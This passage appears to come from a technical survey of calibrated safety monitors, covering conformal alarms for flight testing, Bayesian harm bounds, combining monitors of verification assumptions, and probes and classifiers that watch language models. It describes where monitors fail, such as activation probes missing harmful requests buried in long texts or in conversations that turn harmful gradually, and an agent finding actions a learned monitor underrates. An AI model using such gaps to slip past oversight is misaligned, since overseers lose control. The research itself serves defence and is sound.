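Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, calibrated a monitor on violations alone. It tells test pilots when to abort a manoeuvre. The team simulated an aircraft with randomly varied parameters until they had 50 unsafe runs, in which the sideways acceleration reached half the strength of gravity. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. Its score is the squared distance from that state to the nearest one in the unsafe runs, minus the squared distance to the nearest one in the safe runs, so low scores indicate danger.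 The monitor raises an alarm if the score is no higher than the k-th lowest score among the N unsafe runs, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For a miss rate of at most 10%, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. A new unsafe run is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st among the unsafe runs, so the probability that it scores above the threshold is at most 5/51, or just under 10%. For a miss rate of 1%, k would be 51, but there are only 50 runs, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 unsafe runs.

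Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time from a different set of 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 other simulated runs. The average miss rate stayed within the limit. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, and a simpler score based directly on the predicted acceleration raised fewer false alarms. For a real aircraft, the guarantee also requires that the aircraft's parameters resemble a random draw from those in the simulations.

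The monitor also shows the pilot a p-value that rises with danger. A value of 0.3 roughly means that 30% of the unsafe runs looked less dangerous than the current state. It does not mean that the probability of a violation is 30%, because that probability also depends on how often safe flights look the same.

### Coverage is an average

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. If coverage is 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog, and fog makes up a tenth of cases, overall coverage is still 90%, even though a vehicle in fog gets little protection.

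Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for every individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. The method in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) can instead provide guarantees for groups that developers choose in advance, such as foggy and clear images. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software for measuring how far a method falls short of equal coverage.

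The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unusual set can lead to errors on nearly all later cases, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A larger set makes this less likely. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) implies that, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%, the actual coverage has a 95% chance of being at least about 86%.

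### Exchangeability and distribution shift

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive camera frames are not, because each frame resembles the one before. Cairoli and colleagues note that such data requires adapted methods.

Responding to an alarm can also break the assumption by changing what happens next. Ray (2026) studied monitors that block an AI agent's dangerous actions in *What Can Be Enforced?*. If blocking changes what the agent proposes next, scores recorded without blocking may not be enough to determine the error rates. Ray also notes that a monitor can satisfy the conformal guarantee by blocking everything. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem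 for groups of robots, where updating the robots' safety margins changes how they move and therefore the errors the margins should cover.

If the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not, developers can weight the calibration cases to match the new mix. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method. Each case's weight is its input's probability in use divided by that input's probability in the calibration data. For example, if 10% of calibration images are foggy but 40% of images in use are, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each clear image gets 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

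Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so half of the sample is effectively lost. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that coverage then varies more from one calibration set to another. Developers also have to know or estimate the weights, which is much harder for raw images than for two kinds of weather.

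Another approach is to assume a limit on the size of the shift. The theorem on early stopping also shows that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, coverage falls by at most ρ. For example, 90% coverage stays at or above 85% when ρ is 0.05. The monitor in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a different measure of shift and widens its prediction ranges to compensate. It then calculates the worst margin within those ranges and triggers a safety override if that margin is negative. Both guarantees depend on the assumed limit, and calibration data alone can't show how far conditions will shift.

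Adaptive conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues used for their race car, needs no such limit. It adjusts the threshold after each outcome. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.02, the tolerated error level falls by 0.018 after an error and rises by 0.002 after a success. The changes cancel out when one prediction in ten is wrong.

*Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the costs of AI agents, trained its system on short conversations and tested it on long ones. A fixed threshold gave 98.8% coverage instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. The adaptive threshold brought coverage back to 90.0%. However, an adaptive threshold requires feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was correct, which is difficult to get when an alarm stops the system, as in Cluitmans's braking tests.

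If developers can measure what has changed, they can also generate new calibration data. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) train a model to produce synthetic traffic for any observed density, then calibrate on the synthetic data. This worked in simulation, but it relies on the model producing realistic traffic at densities that may be rare in its training data.

### A cautious Bayesian bound

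Conformal prediction assumes little about how the world works but needs exchangeable data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that one theory on a given list is true. From this it derives an upper bound on the probability that a particular action will cause harm, defined as violating a safety specification. The bound holds even as conditions change, provided the true theory describes the change.

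A theory here is a complete set of probabilities for what the system will observe and for whether each action causes harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability. After an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all theories. The rescaled value is the theory's posterior probability.

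An ordinary Bayesian estimate averages the risk over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. This can be far too low if the true theory has a small posterior. Using the most alarming theory on the list would be safe but would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most alarming theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is

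P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every step. This is because the data come from the true theory, so the chance that its posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ.

Consider four theories that started with equal priors of 0.25:

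| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average risk is 5.4%. An 80% guarantee (δ = 0.2) requires α to be below 0.05. With α = 0.04, C stays because 0.08 is more than 4% of 0.98. D drops out because 0.02 is less than 4% of 1, so the bound is 30%. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0125, which brings D back and raises the bound to 90%.

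A simpler rule for independent observations from a fixed distribution selects the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, which is C in this example. With enough data, C's risk is an upper bound on the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The most demanding assumption is that the list contains the true theory. If it doesn't, the posterior may concentrate on the closest theory available, which may understate the risk. The list must also be finite or countable, and developers have to specify harm so that each theory can assign it a probability.

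### Testing and computing the bound

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeds a limit, the system explodes and the episode ends. There are 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the monitor rejected almost every action, so the agent stayed safe but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the cautious bound did about as well as the ordinary Bayesian average, so the test showed no clear practical advantage to using it.

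Even a monitor given the true theory did not keep the agent safe when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. If each of an episode's 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be much lower than the acceptable risk for the whole episode.

With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. This is generally intractable for realistic theories, and finding the set of plausible theories is even harder, because the monitor has to search for an alarming one before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these calculations, but the networks' errors could invalidate the bound. An agent that learns to choose actions might also find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Cairoli and colleagues warn that Bayesian uncertainty offers no guarantee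 by itself, because it depends on the prior and usually on approximations. They suggest using it to adjust the width of conformal prediction intervals, which keeps the conformal guarantee.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the Bayesian bound and proposes Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the theory of this system further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor estimates the posterior probability of harm both if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. A rise in probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 to the log-odds, and a rise from 0.01% to 1% adds 4.6.

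This guardrail uses the average over theories with a cautious limit, so it lacks the earlier bound's protection when the true theory has a small posterior. The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different risk, that training produces a dangerous predictor, and bounds its probability at C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure either. They also define danger by the posterior rather than by what is true, so the theorem offers no protection against hazards that the training data do not reveal.

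## Combining monitors of several assumptions

A safety proof usually depends on several assumptions. Developers who have a calibrated monitor for each one still need to estimate the probability that the whole proof applies. Ruchkin and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. Developers verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula for the combinations of assumptions that are sufficient for safety. They then build a calibrated monitor for each assumption and combine the outputs into a confidence that the formula is true. Confidence again means the probability that the assumptions hold, not that they are violated.

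### From a proof to a formula

The simplest formula joins all the assumptions with "and", but this is often too strict because some assumptions matter only in certain situations. In their position paper on the underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore take each assumption in turn and work out when its violation could lead to an accident, much as safety engineers do for component failures. They list six assumptions:

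- A1: the vehicle is in a state for which verification succeeded.
- A2: the vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in the distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
- A4: the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are within limits.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

Let D mean that the detector currently reports an obstacle. A5 is then irrelevant, because the detector hasn't missed the obstacle. If the detector reports nothing, A6 is irrelevant because there is no report that could be false, and A3 is irrelevant because the controller isn't using an obstacle distance. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the formula is:

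(¬D ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (D ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

The position paper prints A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation and is presumably a slip.

Since the vehicle can observe D, only half of the formula matters at any moment. Suppose the detector reports no obstacle and the confidences in A1 to A6 are 0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.92. Multiplying all six gives 0.64, while multiplying the four relevant ones gives 0.77. Leaving out the other two lowers the estimated probability of a violation from 36% to 23% without any change to the monitors.

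Four of the six assumptions concern perception. Li and colleagues found that papers often underspecify such assumptions, so a real list of assumptions may well be incomplete.

### Rules for combining confidences

Ruchkin and colleagues consider several ways to combine the monitors' outputs. For a formula that requires two assumptions, with confidences m₁ and m₂, the rules look like this:

| Rule | Combined confidence | Data needed besides calibrated monitors |
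|---|---|---|
| Product | m₁ × m₂ | None |
| Weighted average | w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂ | Enough to judge how much weight each monitor deserves |
| Power product | m₁ᵃ × m₂ᵇ | Cases labelled by whether both assumptions held, to fit a and b |
| Logistic regression | σ(c + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂) | Cases labelled by whether both assumptions held, to fit c, b₁ and b₂ |
| Sequential Bayes | Prior odds, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each output | How often both assumptions hold, and how each output is distributed when they do and when they don't |

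The product is exact if the monitors are calibrated and the assumptions are independent. An average can be badly wrong for an "and" formula. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, the product is correctly 0, but an equally weighted average is 0.5.

The power product can account for some dependence between assumptions. When both exponents are 1, it is the ordinary product, so two confidences of 0.9 give 0.81. When both are 0.5, the result is 0.9, which is correct if the two assumptions always hold or fail together. Logistic regression can also adapt to dependence, but it needs enough labelled failures, and its weights will reflect the mix of failures the developers collected.

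Sequential Bayes treats each output as new evidence. Suppose both assumptions hold in 90% of cases, or odds of 9 to 1, and each monitor gives an output that is three times as likely when the formula is false. The odds fall to 3 to 1 after the first output and to 1 to 1 after the second, so the confidence is 50%. If the second monitor only repeats the first one's evidence, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, for a confidence of 75%. The same double counting makes the confidence too high when both outputs are reassuring.

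### How the errors add up

Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on how far a combined confidence can be off. For the product, a bound is easy to derive. If the two monitors have maximum calibration errors of e₁ and e₂, then

maximum error of the product ≤ e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂

The worst case occurs when both monitors output 1 and the true probabilities are 1 − e₁ and 1 − e₂. The product is then 1 but should be (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂), and the bound is the difference between these two values.

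The derivation requires e₁ and e₂ to bound the monitors' calibration errors at every output, not just on average. It also requires each assumption and its monitor's output, taken as a pair, to be independent of the other pair. This can fail even when the assumptions are independent, because two monitors that use the same camera can both react to the same patch of glare. Finally, the bounds must hold for the calibration errors in use, which may differ from those in the calibration data.

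The confidence is meant to predict safety, so the framework also includes an end-to-end bound that adds three errors:

P(safe | m) ≥ m − (model error + assumption error + monitor error)

Here m is the combined confidence. Monitor error is the largest amount by which m overstates the probability that the formula is true. Assumption error covers cases where the formula is true but some other condition of the proof fails, such as one that nobody listed. Model error covers cases where every condition holds but the real system still behaves unsafely because the model describes it wrongly. Each limit must hold at every value of m.

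Suppose two monitors output 0.95 and 0.90, with maximum errors of 0.02 and 0.03. The product is 0.855 and its error is at most 0.0494. If the model error is at most 0.01 and the assumption error at most 0.02, the probability of safety is at least 0.855 − 0.0494 − 0.03 ≈ 0.776. The probability of a safety violation is therefore at most 22.4%, compared with 14.5% if all the errors are ignored.

The bound weakens as the number of monitors grows. With ten monitors that each have a maximum error of 0.03, the error of the product can reach 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.26. Calibration data can help developers estimate the monitor error, but they can't use it to find an assumption that is missing from the formula, so the assumption error is the hardest of the three to justify.

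### Two case studies

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework in simulation on the underwater vehicle and on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The monitors estimated whether the system's state was within the range covered by the proof and whether its motion matched the assumed equations.

| System | AUROC of the product | AUROC of the single monitors |
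|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.784 | 0.699 and 0.674 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.821 | 0.796 and 0.659 |

The product did better than either monitor alone in both studies, as one would hope, since each checks for something the other doesn't. The gain was substantial for the car but only 0.025 for the underwater vehicle. Even in the better result, 0.821, the combined monitor ranked a randomly chosen violation below a randomly chosen non-violation about 18% of the time.

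When the assumptions were violated, 18% of the mountain car's runs and 6% of the underwater vehicle's still ended safely, so even a perfect monitor of the assumptions would have raised some alarms on safe runs. These fairly low shares suggest that the assumptions were close to necessary for safety, at least for the simulated violations. Smaller violations would probably have left more runs safe.

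The team also tried to make the combined monitor conservative with the weighted Platt scaling described earlier. This failed for the mountain car because the monitor of the car's motion stayed overconfident at high values. The combined estimate is a product, so it can be close to 1 only when both of its factors are, including the overconfident one.

When the tuning does work, multiplying the monitors' confidences makes the combined estimate even more conservative. As in the earlier example, the weighting can lower a correct confidence of 0.90 to about 0.69. The product for two such monitors is 0.48, although both assumptions, if independent, would hold 81% of the time. The reported probability of a violation would be 52% instead of 19%.

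### When assumptions fail together

Two assumptions that each hold 90% of the time can be related in different ways:

| Relation | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Always fail together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never fail together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If safety requires both assumptions and they always fail together, the product understates the confidence, giving a 19% probability of a violation when the true figure is 10%. The monitor therefore errs on the side of false alarms. If the two assumptions concern redundant sensors and safety requires only one to work, assuming independence gives a 1% probability of failure. The true figure is again 10%, so the developers would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

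Ruchkin and colleagues recognise this problem in their position paper, writing that assumptions about a single component are "almost always correlated". For example, if murky water blurs a sonar image, the obstacle detector may miss an obstacle or report a false one, and its distance estimate will probably be meaningless too. They therefore propose a joint probability model for each component, such as a Bayesian network, which represents how several uncertain quantities depend on one another.

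They consider assumptions about different components often independent, which would permit multiplying their probabilities. Their own example casts some doubt on this, because murky water could degrade both the vehicle's obstacle sonar and its pipeline sonar. But the proof requires the obstacle and pipeline estimates to be accurate at the same time, so this shared cause would make the product too low, which errs on the side of caution.

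The danger is greater for redundant components. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often failures coincide in pairs of language-model agents, where one agent hands its work to the other. The main experiment used fixed rules to score 18,000 tasks. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. The odds of one agent failing were about 780 times higher when the other had failed. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks with this overlap, both would fail on about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

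Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the dependence, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. This suggests that a backup monitor adds little protection if it runs the same model as the first with a new prompt, though the evidence comes from agents doing tasks, not from monitors.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that the share of failures two agents have in common can be a misleading measure of dependence. This share depends partly on how often each agent fails, so comparing shares can rank two pairs with different failure rates in the wrong order.

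### Bounds without independence

Developers who don't know how assumptions depend on each other can still calculate the lowest and highest possible confidence. For n assumptions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, these are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ lowest pᵢ

If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, the probability that both hold is between 0.80 and 0.90. The lower bound soon becomes useless as assumptions are added. For ten such assumptions it is 0, while the probability that all ten hold would be 0.35 if they were independent.

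Measuring how often pairs of assumptions hold together can greatly narrow the possible range for the probability that all of them hold. If three assumptions each hold 90% of the time and nothing else is known, the probability that all three hold is between 0.70 and 0.90. If each pair also holds together 88% of the time, that probability must be between 0.86 and 0.88. Multiplying the three individual probabilities gives 0.729, which is well outside this range.

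Bhardwaj and colleagues use this idea to derive a guarantee from a limited amount of data. They measure how often combinations of components succeed together, put a confidence interval around each rate, and compute the lowest overall reliability consistent with all the intervals. On data from a four-stage system, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.2455 to 0.4116. That is still low, but it required no assumption about dependence between components.

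They prefer this to fitting a copula, which the position paper had suggested as one option. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one according to an assumed pattern of dependence. If that pattern is wrong, more data can narrow the interval around the wrong answer, and Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the interval may eventually exclude the true reliability.

Formulas that mix "and" with "or" need more care. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) illustrates this with an agent that sends files to an outside company. Its figures are probabilities of a violation. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, and the tool that removes sensitive data from it fails with probability 0.1. The agent merges the result with a second file, which is sensitive with probability 0.2. Sending the merged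 file leaks data if the first file is sensitive and the removal fails, or if the second file is sensitive.

If the events are independent, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive, and the two routes never coincide, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks messages at a risk of 30% or more would stop this message only if it used the worst case. Running the same removal tool twice doesn't help if it misses the same data both times, because the probability that both attempts fail is still 0.1, whereas independence would give 0.01.

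Developers lose information if they apply a threshold to each probability before combining them. For example, two messages might have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing secret information. With a threshold of 0.5, neither raises an alarm. Yet the probability that at least one contains secrets is 0.59 if the two are independent, and 0.70 if they never both contain secrets. It is only 0.45 if the second contains secrets only when the first does.

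An exact worst-case calculation must consider every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs. It can overstate the worst-case risk but never understates it. On two sets of agent records, it took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On records of shell commands, with a risk limit of 0.5, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked 70% of them. This comparison favours worst-case methods because the researchers counted actions as violations based on their worst-case risk, whether or not any data would have leaked.

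Assuming independence can also cause needless blocking. The probability that at least one file is sensitive is lower when sensitive files tend to occur together, just as the probability that at least one assumption fails is lower when assumptions tend to fail together. In a version of the test where sensitive files tended to occur together and the monitor had this information, only 61% of the actions blocked under independence at a limit of 0.2 needed blocking, compared with 98% of those blocked under the approximation.

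Worst-case bounds become less useful over long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100%. The probability is 64% if the files are independent and 5% if they are always sensitive together. Without some knowledge of the dependence, the monitor would have to block the agent.

### When the monitors are learned networks

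The monitors in the two case studies relied on filtering and model checking. A filter estimates a hidden state from noisy observations and an explicit model of the system's motion. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) extends this approach by using a model checker to calculate a probability of safety for each state of a simplified model, then combining these probabilities with the filter's current state estimate. The result never overstates safety if the simplified model is conservative and the state estimates are calibrated.

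The combination rules don't depend on how the monitors were built, so learned networks could replace the filters. But developers would then need labelled cases for each assumption, and a simulator may be the only source. Networks trained on the same data or using the same camera may also make the same mistakes. Unfamiliar conditions can make several networks overconfident at once, so the calibration errors measured beforehand may be lower than the actual errors for all of them.

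Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, combined learned scores on a small physical race car. One network predicts from a camera image how likely the car is to be safe up to 50 steps later. A second set of networks supplies two anomaly scores between 0 and 1. The perception score ρ measures how badly a network trained on normal images reconstructs the current ones. The dynamics score δ measures unusual steering patterns and uncertainty about how the scene will change. The system divides the log-odds of safety by

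T = T_k × exp(w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ)

where T_k is fitted for each prediction distance k, and the weights w_ρ and w_δ are fitted on normal and artificially altered data. Setting T to 2 has the same effect as setting c to −0.5 in Platt scaling, so a confidence in safety of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

The team tested the car with darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays, none of which were used for training. With both scores, the average calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method they tried. However, the perception score alone had the same error. Faulty steering made the car drift into unusual positions, which made its camera images unusual, so the perception score also detected faults in the car's motion.

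The bound for the product assumes there is no dependence of this kind, in which a monitor meant for one assumption reacts to violations of another. Multiplying the two scores as if they were independent evidence would have counted some faults twice. Adding the dynamics score still raised the AUROC for detecting disturbed commands from 0.813 to 0.843. Mao and colleagues expect it to help more when a fault doesn't affect the camera images.

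Their formula also behaves differently from a product of confidences, where a low confidence in any assumption always lowers the total. In their formula, anomalies always move the confidence towards 0.5. With T at 2, a confidence in safety of 0.05 rises to 0.19, so anomalies lower the estimated probability of an accident that the monitor was already predicting. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the anomaly scores can never change the decision.

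Mao and colleagues predict safety directly, without a formula that ties the monitors to a proof, so their result has no end-to-end bound. A US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant that runs until June 2028 supported their work. According to NSF's *CPS* award summary, the project is meant to produce separate anomaly scores for perception, dynamics and control, along with symbolic functions that use these scores to predict safety with formal guarantees of calibration.

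## Monitors for language models

Much of a language model's specification is a policy in ordinary language, whereas a runway detector's specification consists mostly of numbers, such as a distance in nautical miles. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give the example of a policy that permits explaining high-school chemistry but restricts helping anyone acquire certain chemicals. No instrument can measure whether a text complies with such a policy, so people or other language models label the data used to train a monitor.

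The inputs are also open-ended. Nobody can list everything a user might type, and the model reads more than user messages. Anthropic's automated checks also cover files, web search results and content from connected applications, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

A harmful request violates an assumption about how people use the model, even if the model responds acceptably by refusing. A harmful answer violates a requirement on the model's behaviour. Developers build monitors for both kinds of violation, and each score below estimates the probability of one. These monitors have to determine from text whether a condition such as "this answer helps someone make a weapon" is true, whereas ProbGuard, the monitor for language-model agents described earlier, starts from yes-or-no conditions.

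### A text classifier

To build their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted categories. A language model trained without safety restrictions then generates requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts to add variety. Finally, the developers fine-tune (further train) a language model to predict whether a text is harmful, and include ordinary harmless text in the training data to reduce false alarms.

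One classifier scores the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop the answer partway through. The loss for this second classifier is

λ · L_text + Σ L_label(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the complete answer will violate the policy, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. L_label grows as p_t moves away from y, and the sum covers every position in the answer. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight.

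Every position gets the label of the complete answer. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. The loss is lowest if the monitor's estimate p_t is 0.5 throughout that paragraph. This is a correct forecast, but a system that stops answers at a threshold of 0.4 would cut off both before anything harmful appeared.

Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

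### A probe on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations for one token, w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ is the same function as in earlier formulas. With activations of (2, 1, 0.5), weights of (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −2, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −1, so p is about 0.27. To train the probe, developers run labelled texts through the primary model without changing it, record the activations, and fit w and b.

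McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, applied a probe to the 8,192 activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The probe needs only a millionth as many because it reuses activations that Llama has already computed to write its answer.

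Only those with access to the primary model's internals can make this saving. The probe also depends on one version of the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the primary model changes a probe's error rates at a fixed threshold, and that fine-tuning for safety changes them more than general fine-tuning does.

Probes that run while a model writes its answer have the same problem, because harmful and harmless answers can share a harmless opening. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score. If an answer had only two positions, with averaged scores of −3 and 2, the weights would be 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low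 score while adding almost nothing to the loss, even if the answer later turns harmful. However, its score no longer estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answers could have serious consequences. This category is broader than policy violations. For example, a patient who asks about a drug dose doesn't violate a policy, but the conversation may deserve a closer check.

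McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They tested the probes on six other collections, including medical conversations and social media posts, with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. The average AUROC was 0.916. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. They therefore recommend probes as a first filter that passes cases to a more computationally intensive monitor. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting improved its performance.

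### Short and long texts

A probe produces a score for each token, and developers must pool these into one score for the whole text. They can take the mean, the maximum, or the highest average over any run of consecutive tokens. An attention probe uses a weighted average instead and learns which tokens should count most:

score = Σ a_j (v · x_j), with a_j = exp(q · x_j) / Σ exp(q · x_k)

Here v determines each token's score and q determines its weight. In the high-stakes tests, the mean and the weighted averages worked best. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the whole conversation often matters for judging the stakes. The texts were fairly short, averaging 23 to 804 tokens depending on the collection.

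The mean works badly when a short harmful passage appears in a long text. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful passage each score 4 and all other tokens score −2. In a text of 20 tokens, the mean is 1 and p is 0.73. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is −1.94 and p is 0.13. The highest average over ten consecutive tokens is 4 in both texts, which gives a p of 0.98.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use a moving average of token scores. Each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the highest average becomes the text's score. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If a harmless text has 1,000 passages, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring too high, the text has almost a 10% chance of triggering an alarm.

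*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports both false positives and false negatives for probes developed at Google DeepMind. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of them only on short texts and conversations, and set the thresholds without long texts. To test the probes on long texts, the team added whole code repositories to short requests, producing texts of up to about a million tokens.

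| Probe | Trained on long texts | Violations missed in long texts | False alarms on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | No | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | No | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | No | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long texts solved most of the problem but took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Changing the pooling worked nearly as well without these extra resources. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token probe for further experiments after seeing its test results, so its figures may be slightly too favorable.

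Each harmful text in the long tests contains a single harmful request, placed before, after or between repositories of related code. The ten-token probe missed 26% of violations in conversations that became harmful over several turns and 9% in short requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 14% in the conversations and 9% in the short requests. An average over ten tokens can detect a harmful sentence but is less suited to a conversation that becomes harmful gradually.

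### Topic and wording

A probe may learn to recognise a topic instead of a violation. Kramár and colleagues tested this with harmless questions about computer security, such as requests to explain a past data breach. The ten-token probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of these questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a text classifier did.

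A single word can also change a monitor's output. The high-stakes probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the team removed the word "emergency". However, a classifier based on word counts did much worse than the probe on the same test datasets, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

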